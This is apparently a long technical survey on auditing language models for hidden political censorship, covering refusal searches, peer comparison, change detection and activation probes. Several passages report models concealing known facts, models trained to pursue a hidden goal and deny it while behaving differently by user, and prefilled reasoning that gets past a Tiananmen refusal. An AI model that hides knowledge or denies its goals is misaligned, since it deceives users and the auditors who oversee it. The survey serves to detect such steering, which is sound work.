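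The search therefore added little on a model with no hidden restrictions, but it was useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with further training in reasoning. Direct questions did not reveal the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, while the search found refusals on Taiwan, protests, human rights and censorship, among others. The original Llama model did not refuse these topics, which suggests that the refusals came from the later training.

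Rager and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't show that anyone intended a refusal. In one of their cases, Perplexity had retrained a DeepSeek model to remove its political censorship. The full-precision version refused none of the ten sensitive topic groups that the researchers compared, but a version compressed to 8 bits per weight to save memory refused all ten. Perplexity's public service was running the compressed version, so users met censorship that the company had tried to remove. Perplexity fixed the problem in April 2025.

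The search also requires a service that lets outsiders write the start of a reply, and most services don't. It finds refusals but not omissions, and finding a high share of known topics on one model is weak evidence of how many it misses on another.

### Cut-off reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, but Rager and colleagues noticed that when the 70B version refused, its reasoning section usually closed as soon as it opened. To test how well this cut-off reasoning predicts a refusal, they took 300 responses, half of them refusals. Reasoning was cut off in 96% of the refusals (a recall of 0.96), but only 60% of the responses with cut-off reasoning were refusals (a precision of 0.60).

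We can use these two rates to work out how common the sign was in the 150 responses that weren't refusals. About 144 of the 150 refusals had it. If those make up 60% of the responses with the sign, there were 240 such responses, and the other 96 weren't refusals. The sign therefore appeared in 64% of non-refusals, so seeing it multiplies the odds of a refusal by only 0.96/0.64 = 1.5. Its absence is more informative, since it divides the odds by 9.

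Many of the other cases were harmless short answers, and some were longer replies that followed official Chinese positions. The sign may therefore mark memorized answers, whether or not they are refusals, and could help an auditor find recited official positions that don't look like refusals.

The researchers then tested whether cutting off the reasoning causes the refusal. They took 100 harmless questions that the model normally answered and forced the reasoning section to stay empty. The model refused only three, including one about types of tea and their origins, so an empty reasoning section rarely causes a refusal by itself. The most likely explanation is that training on ready-made refusals taught the model to both skip the reasoning and refuse when asked about certain topics.

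A second measurement seems to point to a small causal effect, but the direction of the effect is unclear. The researchers subtracted the model's raw score for "Okay" as the first word of the answer from its raw score for "Sorry", and the difference was 3.43 times as large with empty reasoning as with normal reasoning. The ratio would be the same if the difference went from 1 to 3.43, which makes "Sorry" more likely, or from −1 to −3.43, which makes it less likely.

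The experiment also doesn't show whether the empty reasoning section matters on forbidden topics. When the researchers started the reasoning with words suggesting that the model knew the answer, it gave a detailed account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which it otherwise refused to discuss. This could mean that any reasoning weakens the refusal, or that these particular words encouraged an answer. Starting the reasoning with neutral words on the same topics would help distinguish between these explanations.

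The same caution applies to other signs of steering. A pattern that appears in nearly every steered answer can still be a by-product, which a developer could remove without changing the refusals. To show that it is a cause, an auditor has to change the pattern and check whether the refusals change too.

### Separating political refusals from safety refusals

A model that declines to help organize a riot may be avoiding violence or protecting a government. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these motives by removing the political content from prompts. They started with 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half based on tweets censored in five countries and half on questions sensitive in China, adapted to other countries. GPT-4o then extracted the topics of each prompt, and the researchers asked the model being tested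 whether it could answer questions about those topics.

They measured the effect as

S = 1 − (refusal rate on the new prompts / refusal rate on the original prompts)

An S of 100% means that the refusals disappeared, and 0 means that nothing changed. The rates count only complete refusals and leave out irrelevant or nonsensical replies.

| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, new | S |
|---|---|---|---|
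| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 97% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 81% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 54% |

The paper interprets these numbers in two opposite ways, so their meaning is unclear. Its introduction treats a fall in refusals as a sign of political censorship, on the grounds that the political content must have caused the refusals that disappeared. By that reading, Llama 3.3 70B shows the most censorship of the seven models. The method section treats the remaining refusals as censorship because the new prompts contain nothing harmful, and by that reading the same model shows the least. The paper's conclusions follow the second reading and single out DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 8B.

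The result for Llama 3.1 8B is especially doubtful because 87% of its replies to the new prompts were irrelevant or nonsensical. Refusals made up only 3.4% of all its replies, but 26.7% when those failures are excluded. For Llama 3.3 70B, partial refusals rose from 9% to 20%, so complete and partial refusals together fell only by half, from 42% to 21%.

The new prompts also change more than the politics. A model can easily say yes when asked whether it can answer questions about a subject, but it may still refuse the first real question. The political subject can also remain in the list of topics. In many cases the rewriting probably removed the request and kept the politics, which is nearly the reverse of what the test needs.

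Yadav and colleagues also tried to erase the concept of politics from the activations of two small models. The refusal rate fell from 63% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 9% for OLMo 7B. This method has the advantage of keeping the original request, but it needs white-box access and may damage other abilities. The safety classifier LlamaGuard 3 stopped working altogether after the same treatment.

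A cleaner test would vary the politics and the harm separately while keeping the task the same. The auditor could ask for a leaflet announcing a peaceful march, against either a government or the closure of a football stadium, and then for leaflets urging each crowd to burn down a building. If a model refused nearly all the violent requests, but also 60% of the peaceful political ones and only 5% of the peaceful football ones, concern about violence could not explain the gap between the two peaceful cases. Repeating the test with other governments would show whether the refusals apply to political protest in general or to protest against one state in particular.

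## What does comparison with other models show?

When there is no answer key, an auditor can ask several models the same questions and look for one that departs from the rest on the suspect topic. The auditor can also compare a model with a copy of itself on another company's servers, or with its own answers from a month earlier.

### How RAVEN works

RAVEN (Response Anomaly Vigilance) looks for answers that a model repeats without variation and that other models reject. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, ran it in four steps:

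1. They chose 12 sensitive topics, such as vaccination, immigration and Tesla, and three perspectives on each. GPT-4o wrote ten prompts for every combination, varying the wording and focus, which made 360 prompts.
2. They put each prompt to five models six times, at a temperature of 0.7 so that the answers could vary.
3. GPT-4o-mini grouped each model's six answers by meaning. The spread over the groups gives the semantic entropy, which is zero if all six answers mean the same.
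4. They took one answer from each model's largest group, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the other models' answers agreed with it.

A model gets a flag on a prompt if its entropy is at most 0.3 and at least 60% of its peers disagree with it. With four peers, that means at least three. Each flag then gets a suspicion score from 0 to 100:

S = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence

Confidence is 100 when the entropy is zero and falls as the entropy rises. Divergence depends on both the share of peers that disagree and how strongly they disagree. For example, Mistral 7B praised Tesla's handling of Autopilot safety in all six answers, while three of its four peers disagreed. Its score of 92.5 corresponds to a confidence of 100 and a divergence of 87.5.

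RAVEN calculates entropy from six answers to the same prompt, so a flag means that the model repeats itself when it gets the same question again. To find out whether the model keeps its position when the question is reworded, an auditor would have to pool the answers to different versions of the question.

### What RAVEN found

The five models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. RAVEN raised only 14 flags in 1,800 combinations of model and prompt, or 0.8%, and flagged at least one model in 9 of the 12 topics. If 14 flags were spread over 12 topics at random, they would fall in 12 × [1 − (11/12)¹⁴] topics on average, or about 8.5. The spread over nine topics therefore doesn't suggest that any topic is special.

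Min and colleagues also tested RAVEN on models in which they had implanted an opinion. They trained four small open models on 100 questions and answers that were all negative about one celebrity, mixed with 100 ordinary ones. On a five-point scale of favorability, the models' answers about the celebrity averaged 1.0 to 1.8 points lower than their answers on other subjects. RAVEN flagged 71% to 100% of the relevant prompts, depending on the model. Its scores stayed low for models trained the same way with shuffled labels.

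The lower figure, 71.4%, can't come from the 30 prompts that RAVEN normally uses for a topic, but it matches 5 out of 7, so the test may have been very small. The test also used a crude slant, and a subtler one would presumably be harder to catch.

Still, the contrast with the ordinary models is useful, because a broad rule about a topic should produce many flags on that topic, as the implanted opinion did. The highest count for any ordinary model was three flags on 30 prompts, for GPT-4o on climate change.

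The implanted models also hedged in about 87% of their answers about the celebrity, using distancing phrases such as "supposedly influential". Because these phrases weaken a claim, someone counting hedging words would take them for caution, but here they expressed the slant.

### How much does a unanimous answer mean?

With six answers, the lowest possible entropy above zero comes from a split of five to one:

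−(5/6 × ln 5/6 + 1/6 × ln 1/6) ≈ 0.45

With six answers, even a five-to-one split is above the default threshold of 0.3, so only unanimous answers qualify. Min and colleagues report the same 14 flags at thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and count this as a sign of robustness, but the number could not have changed because only unanimous answers qualify at all three. It rose to 17 at a threshold of 0.5, which admits five-to-one splits. Since every flagged model has a confidence of 100 at the default threshold, the score reduces to 40 + 0.6 × divergence, and RAVEN ranks its flags by divergence alone.

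Requiring unanimity makes the test miss many cases. Suppose a hidden instruction makes a model give the approved answer 90% of the time. The chance that all six answers agree is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so RAVEN would miss the model on nearly half of the prompts even if every peer disagreed. With ten answers, the chance of unanimity falls to 35%, and a nine-to-one split still has too much entropy (0.33) to qualify. With twelve, one dissenting answer is allowed, and the chance of qualifying rises to 66%.

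These misses matter little for a broad rule. If the rule affects all 30 prompts on a topic, we should expect about 16 flags, which would be hard to overlook. But RAVEN could easily miss a rule about one event, which might affect only one or two prompts.

Unanimity is also common in models that nobody has steered. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered hard science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the runs, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The questions had only four options, which made agreement easier to reach than in open-ended answers, but it is clearly common for a model to repeat itself. Most of the evidence behind a RAVEN flag therefore has to come from the peer models.

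### When the outlier is right

RAVEN does not check whether an answer is correct. Three flags received the maximum score of 100, and two of them illustrate the problem.

The first concerns a middle-ground approach to climate change. GPT-4o replied that such an approach would "undermine the urgency of scientific warnings", while all four peers acknowledged trade-offs. GPT-4o's reply could be a slant if the compromise is between two policies, such as two carbon taxes, but not if it is between climate science and its denial, since that compromise would misrepresent the evidence. GPT-4o was also by far the most capable of the five models, so it may well have differed from the others because it was right.

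The second was a question about whether any philosophical arguments support an uncertain stance on vaccination. Mistral answered no, and the other four models answered yes. Mistral's answer was probably wrong if taken literally, since people have made such arguments, good or bad. But the other models were not a reliable standard. Llama 3.1 attributed the view to the philosophers John Rawls and Michael Sandel, which looks doubtful, and the Qwen model suggested that severe harm to individuals could outweigh the public health benefits.

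The vaccination flag also depended on the model that judged agreement. When Min and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with three open models in turn, the flag disappeared with two of them. The smaller models tended to classify conflicting answers as neutral instead of contradictory. The largest replacement, with 14 billion parameters, reproduced all 17 flags that GPT-4o-mini had produced at the looser threshold.

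Min and colleagues describe flags as a way to choose cases for review, and this seems right. An auditor would next check the flagged answers against evidence, which still requires an answer key, but for 14 answers instead of 1,800.

### Measuring distance from a panel

Arbabi and Kerschbaum ask each model a set of questions only once, so the target does not have to repeat itself. They measure in two ways how far each model's answers are from the others'.

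The first uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. For N questions and K models, the target's deviation is its average distance from the other models:

D = (1/N) × Σᵢ [1/(K − 1)] × Σₖ [1 − cos(target's answer to i, model k's answer to i)]

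A significance test compares one model's deviation with the average deviation of the other models. The method needs few resources and is repeatable, but an unusual style can increase the deviation even without deliberate steering.

In the second method, a model judge rates every answer for signs of a provider's policy. On the longest scale, 1 is a neutral, factual reply, 4 is soft evasion and 10 is full censorship. For each question, Arbabi and Kerschbaum subtract the median score of the other models from the target's score, then take the median of these differences over all questions. They estimate the uncertainty of this final median by randomly resampling the questions 20,000 times.

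The comparison covered eight deployments of six models, using 100 questions about China, 100 about the United States and 50 about Meta. DeepSeek-R1 appeared twice, once on DeepSeek's site and once on Amazon's servers. Llama 4 also appeared twice, as an open model and as Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. The last column of the table gives the difference from the other deployments, as judged by GPT-5.2 on the ten-point scale.

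| Deployment | Questions | Average distance | Range for unrelated models | Judged difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, own site | China | 0.056 | 0.026–0.029 | +6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Amazon | China | 0.029 | 0.026–0.029 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, own site | US | 0.030 | 0.025–0.033 | 0.0 |
| Meta AI | Meta | 0.052 | 0.028–0.034 | +2.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0.030 | 0.028–0.034 | 0.0 |

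A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave +7.0 for DeepSeek's site on China and +2.5 for Meta AI on Meta.

The contrast between China and the United States works like the double comparison, but uses distance instead of the confidence gap. If DeepSeek's site had an unusual writing style or avoided politics in general, it should have stood out on American controversies too. It didn't, so the cause must be more specific to China.

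The result is less clear for Meta AI, whose distance exceeded the other models' average by 0.006 even on the US questions. The excess was 0.025 on questions about Meta, so general style could account for about a quarter of it. Both judges found a clear difference on the Meta questions but nothing unusual on the US questions.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum also treated each of the eight deployments as the target in turn. On China and on Meta, only the expected deployment stood out. On the United States, the embedding test flagged Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but neither judge confirmed this. They therefore recommend the embedding test for screening and the judge for confirmation.

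### What the significance tests leave out

The embedding test gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ for DeepSeek's site on China, so new questions of the same kind would almost certainly give a similar result with the same eight deployments. The result is much weaker evidence about models in general, because any one of eight deployments has a 1/8 chance of ranking first by luck. Press reports had singled out DeepSeek on China, but they gave less reason to expect Meta AI to stand out on Meta, because the report about that chatbot concerned questions on Indian politicians. Even if both count as named in advance, the chance of both ranking first by luck is 1/64, or about 1.6%. This is decent evidence, though far weaker than the printed p-values suggest.

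The judged score has a different weakness because it uses a median, which doesn't reflect changes that affect fewer than half of the questions. If a rule raises the score by seven points on 40 of 100 questions and the other 60 differences are zero, the median difference is zero and the audit reports no deviation. The test can therefore detect a rule that affects most questions, but it will miss a narrower one unless the auditor also reports how many questions show a large difference.

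The scale also gives any refusal at least 9 points, whatever the reason, so a service may score high because it declined to answer, even if the answers it does give aren't slanted.

### The same model on different servers

When the open DeepSeek-R1 answers a question on Amazon's servers but DeepSeek's own site does not, ignorance and slanted training data are both unlikely explanations, since the two services supposedly run the same weights. The difference should come from something that one of the companies added or changed in serving the model. Few other black-box tests show so precisely where a rule was applied.

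Other researchers have found the same pattern in a second Chinese company's model. According to *R1dacted* (2025), Alibaba's QwQ-32B censored very little when the researchers ran it themselves, but its official web version was much stricter.

The Amazon result does not rule out censorship in DeepSeek's weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as partly learned by the model and partly added by filters on the official app. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* points out that some of it carries over to models trained on R1's output, which a filter alone could not explain. The copy on Amazon's servers should therefore still avoid some topics.

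The design of the comparison may have hidden this. The median would miss censorship on a minority of questions, and the embedding test compared the Amazon copy with a group that included DeepSeek's own site, an outlier that raised the group's average distance from about 0.027 to 0.032. If a tenth of the Amazon copy's answers had been as unusual as those on DeepSeek's site, its average would have been only about 0.030, and the test would still have found nothing.

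Two services can also differ by accident or for harmless reasons. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine model providers and seven hosting companies disclose about the models they serve. They found several ways in which one name can cover different behaviour:

- Version: DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months.
- Filters: Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's own service for developers does not.
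- Precision: six of the seven hosts do not disclose whether they compress the weights. As Rager and colleagues found with Perplexity's model, compression alone can bring back refusals.
- Chatbots: none of the seven providers that offer both a chatbot and a service for developers say which exact version the chatbot runs.

Meta AI's caution about Meta might come from a rule about the company, but it might also come from a different version of Llama 4 or from general instructions for a consumer product.

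An auditor can reduce these doubts by running the open weights on their own computer, at full precision and without a system prompt. If this copy answers a question and both commercial services refuse, each service probably has its own filter or instructions. If only one refuses, the auditor knows which company to ask. Checking first that the services run the same model also helps. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a test that identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases, using forty one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color". A system prompt could also change these answers, so a mismatch does not prove that the weights differ.

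Comparison can also detect steering added by fine-tuning. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) recommends giving identical prompts to a fine-tuned model and its base model, and treats the difference as a direct measure of the ideology that fine-tuning added. This overstates what the difference shows, because fine-tuning also changes style, length and willingness to answer. The auditor still needs control topics to separate these changes from a political one.

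### A test with known doses

To see how much steering their method can detect, Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek's site, which is evasive about China, and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek's share was 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The measured deviation rose steadily with this share under both methods, and it was detectable after one pass through the training data.

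This experiment is valuable because the researchers knew in advance how much each model had been steered, which is rare in this field. It shows that training on more evasive replies raises the reading, but other changes to a model might raise it too. To check, the researchers would need to test models with harmless changes, such as training on another writer's style, and at least one model trained only on Claude's answers. The description also suggests that they tested the models on the training questions. If so, a model could have memorized the evasive replies, and the effect might be smaller on new questions about China.

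### Comparing a model with its earlier answers

A model's own past answers make a convenient baseline, because training data, style and general caution are mostly the same on both dates. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a test that was designed to show whether two services use the same system prompt. It works as follows:

1. The auditor writes a few open questions on a topic and collects several answers to each.
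2. Later, the auditor collects the same number of new answers.
3. An embedding model turns all the answers into lists of numbers, and the auditor averages the lists for each date and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages.
4. The auditor shuffles the old and new answers to each question at random, recalculates the similarity, and repeats this many times.

If the model hasn't changed, shuffling the dates should make no difference. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a similarity no higher than the one from the real dates. If only 1% do, the model has probably changed.

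Kröger and Barkett simulated a change by adding a bias to the system prompt. In one experiment, the prompt gave the model a religious belief. In another, it made the model believe a conspiracy theory without mentioning it, and the questions were about politics in general. The test's accuracy was between 95% and 100% for every model. Across all the experiments, it missed 10 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons without a change.

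The researchers also took the long system prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4 and wrote a version with a conservative Christian outlook. The test was right in all 50 comparisons, but all 50 used the same biased version, so they amount to one example. The researchers could not test the prompt behind the real Grok incident because xAI never published it.

The method's main problem is that it reacts to almost any change. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that even a spelling mistake in the system prompt can cause a detectable difference. They tested only changes to system prompts, so its performance on retraining or changes to search results is unknown. An auditor who runs the test daily at a threshold of 0.05 can also expect about 18 false alarms a year, even if the model never changes.

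Real changes are common too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four affected open models, whose users might expect more stability. Two hosts declined to give details when the researchers asked. Most such changes are probably maintenance, so an alarm by itself is very weak evidence of steering.

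The auditor can get stronger evidence by running the same test on control topics and comparing the size of the changes. If a model's answers about one politician change a lot and its answers about twenty others hardly change, routine maintenance is a less likely cause. The auditor could also save money by first running a cheaper test that detects any change in the model, and asking the political questions only when it finds one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes such a test, which uses prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model alters the output. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that needs only text.

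Monitoring a model over time shows when its answers changed, which a comparison with peers does not. An auditor can then check whether the change came just after a lawsuit, an election or a new regulation. But monitoring can't reveal steering that was there from the beginning, since the first answers already contain it.

### Choosing the peers

RAVEN and the panel method both assume that unsteered models would mostly agree and make different mistakes. If the peer models make the same mistakes, several of them may provide little more evidence than one.

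*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. The models chose the same wrong answer in 42% of these cases on one set of tests and 60% on another, at least about double the rate expected by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. For n peers whose errors have equal variance and correlate at ρ, the equivalent number of independent peers is

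n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Three peers whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent peers, and a hundred would be equivalent to only 1.3. The true figure for an audit is probably better, because some of the shared error comes from unlikely events, which make every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

The natural remedy is to choose peers from different developers, but this may help less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If both have an error rate of p, the rate is

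p² + ρp(1 − p)

One study used probes to read the verdicts of 15 open models. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared errors rose slightly. This is because shared errors depend on the error rate as well as the correlation. By the formula, at an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving the error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 4.2%.

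Auditors should therefore choose comparison models for accuracy at least as much as for variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, but the total number of shared mistakes can still fall because these models make fewer mistakes overall.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The auditor asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "The dam failed before the inspection" and "The dam did not fail before the inspection". Exactly one is true, so two models that accept both must share an error. A consistent content rule would instead make both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and the check can't detect that.

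Studies disagree about how similar models are when they write freely. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different developers often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers fell into two main groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the analysis with 15 models and found more than two groups on all 12 topics tested. It also objected that nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. An auditor can avoid this dispute by measuring how much the chosen peer models differ on the control topics.

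### Peers that learned from the target

Developers often train a new model on an existing model's answers, which can pass on a content rule. In the dose test, for example, Llama became evasive about China by learning from DeepSeek's answers. If that version of Llama were used as a comparison model, DeepSeek would look more normal.

A few peers that behave like the target can hide a rule. RAVEN flags the target only if three of four peers disagree with it, so two peers that share its position prevent a flag. The judged score compares the target with the median peer score, which is the fourth-highest when there are seven peers. If four of them are as evasive as the target, its deviation is zero. The test doesn't flag the three that answer normally either, because it flags only scores above the median.

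The peer models' origin matters for the same reason. Arbabi and Kerschbaum note that most of their models are Western and that a panel of Eastern models could give different results. In a mostly Chinese panel, evasive answers about Taiwan might be the norm, and the embedding test might flag a Western model for answering plainly.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum treat each model as the target in turn, which helps find peers that are themselves unusual. They warn that this cannot detect a bias shared by the whole group. A finding would be more reassuring if it held with different peers, so auditors should repeat the analysis with peers from several countries, leave out each peer in turn, and exclude models known to have learned from the target.

 

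Access can also limit the choice of peer models. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. An auditor who follows those terms strictly may have to use the peers that are available instead of the best ones.

### Policies that every provider shares

Comparing providers cannot reveal a rule that all of them follow. Such a rule might come from a law that applies to all of them, a shared fear of bad publicity, or similar guidelines for the people who rate answers.

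*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) describes a pattern of this kind, though not necessarily a deliberate one. The researchers established which side each model favored on a question, then had simulated users ask for advice. The replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. Every model showed a gap, and fewer than one reply in five disclosed that the model had a view.

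Comparing these models with each other would show which one tilts its advice most, but the tilt they share would look normal. The researchers found the shared tilt by comparing each model's replies to different users, which requires no other models. For checkable facts, an answer key also works, even when every model makes the same false statement.

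## Can a model's internals show that it knows more than it says?

A model that never learned a fact and a model trained to deny it can give the same answer. Comparing them with other models shows that the answer is unusual, but not which kind of model gave it. White-box access can help, because an auditor with the weights can read or change the model's activations, or train the model further. For an audit, a model knows a fact if someone can recover the fact from the model without supplying it. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "know", since a model can hold two conflicting accounts at once.

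### Recovering facts from censored models

The most direct evidence comes from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, a March 2026 study of open Chinese models. Its main tests used two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, such as Falun Gong (a banned religious movement), Tibet and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered all 960 questions five times. GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 100 and gave every refusal a 50. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, but limited how many could come from one subject. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

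The reference facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which answered each question 20 times. The researchers had another model split these answers into single claims, then merged duplicates and dropped any claim that appeared fewer than three times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked the remaining claims. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. One is that the police detained the writer Liu Xiaobo in late 2008 for his part in Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform.

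The researchers then tried several ways of getting fuller answers. Some changed only the text around the question, some changed the model's activations, and some trained the model further on examples of honesty. None of the methods used material about the censored subjects. Gemini 3 Flash compared ten answers per question with the reference facts. A fact counted as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true. The table gives the method that recovered the most facts from each model.

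| Model | Recovered, usual answers | Recovered, best method | Contradicted, usual answers | Contradicted, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 73.2% | 43.8% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 85.9% | 22.2% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 92.0% | 24.8% | 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 30.8% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 32.2% | 7.2% |

Honesty training was the best method for Qwen3-VL-8B. Its training examples can't have taught the model why the police detained Liu Xiaobo, so that information must already have been in the model's weights. For the other four models, the best method changed only the input text, so some of this evidence is available without white-box access.

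Longer answers may explain part of the gain, because they have room for more facts. But longer answers would probably also contradict more facts, and contradictions fell in every model.

### Can a model recognize its own false answers?

The researchers also gave each model its own answers to judge, presented as another model's work, and asked whether they were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In a separate test, they asked the model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased. They scored only clear cases. For example, an answer counted as truthful only if it included more than half of the reference facts and contradicted none.

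| Judge | Qwen3-32B: false answers flagged | Qwen3-32B: truthful answers flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: false answers flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| Same model, answer shown as another's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Same model, asked directly | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Qwen3-32B judged its own answers almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini, the uncensored model, judged them. Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of false answers flagged and the share of truthful answers passed) was 86%, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1-mini. The smaller model reached 83% on its own answers, compared with 96% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini had an advantage because the reference facts came from its own answers.

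The figures for the smaller model's truthful answers are very uncertain. All but one of the percentages the study reports for them match a total of just 31 answers, so 29.0% would be nine answers and 6.5% would be two.

When asked directly, the smaller model admitted fault more often after truthful answers than after false ones, so its admissions were worse than chance at identifying false answers. The same model could judge the same answers well when they seemed to come from elsewhere. But this doesn't prove that it knew the missing facts, because the question also asked about bias and evasion, and a model could reject an evasive answer without knowing what the answer had left out.

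### How a probe is trained

A probe replaces the model's verdict with a reading of its activations. The auditor runs the model on labelled examples, records the list of numbers h that it computes at one layer, and fits a set of weights w and a constant b so that

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

is close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. The probe can then score new answers.

The auditor needs a threshold to turn scores into verdicts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* scored 10,000 answers to ordinary requests and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceeded, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1% on answers of that kind.

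The false-alarm rate was far higher on political answers from Qwen3-32B. The probe flagged 85.7% of the false answers but also 43.0% of the truthful ones, so a flag only doubles the odds that an answer is false. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it flagged 68.7% of the false answers and 3.2% of the truthful ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by about 21. But the 3.2% is probably one answer in 31, and two more false alarms would have reduced the factor to about 7. An auditor should set the threshold using truthful answers on equally sensitive topics.

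These probes were trained on 306 pairs of examples unrelated to Chinese politics. Both examples in a pair contained the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and differed only in whether the user had asked for accurate or inaccurate information. The probes therefore learned to recognize a request for falsehood, and it is somewhat surprising that this transferred to censored answers at all. They did much worse on a standard test of true and false statements, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.53 (guessing gives 0.5).

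### Do better probes read belief?

Later probes did much better on the same 90 questions. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of probe on about 153,000 transcripts. In most of these, the conversation itself shows whether the last reply is false. They then tested the probes on political answers from six models. Every kind of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

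The test was easier than an audit would be. Claude Haiku 4.5 had scored each answer for deceptiveness from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only answers that scored above 90 or below 10. Haiku had only the question and the answer to judge from, so the difference between the two groups was visible in the text. A probe could have succeeded by detecting the phrasing of the official line, regardless of what the tested model knew.

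Another experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues avoids this problem. They used models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two models could give the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other, so the wording did not reveal which model was lying. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more on five of eight such models. This is good evidence that activations can contain information about honesty that the text does not.

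But the probe's results can depend on the situation. One of these models promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may, in a sense, not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. An audit under the wrong conditions could therefore miss a rule completely.

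A useful control is to train a second probe on the activations of a different model reading the same text. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) used this comparison to test how well probes predict whether a model's answer is correct. The model's own activations had an advantage of only about 5%, and only on factual questions where the models disagreed. If an outside model's activations reveal a false political answer equally well, the original probe is probably detecting something in the wording.

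A probe that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because a probe can fail even when the model has the fact. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes worked across several kinds of truth but missed sycophantic lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points to cases where a probe fails although the information is still readable from the activations, and cites work in which a change of style alone reduced probes to chance accuracy.

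### Is the answer hidden or missing?

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a method that police examiners use to find out whether a suspect recognizes a detail of a crime. The examiner presents the true detail among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto's version presents a model with a multiple-choice question and records its activations x at the last token of each option. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, the direction of recognition is

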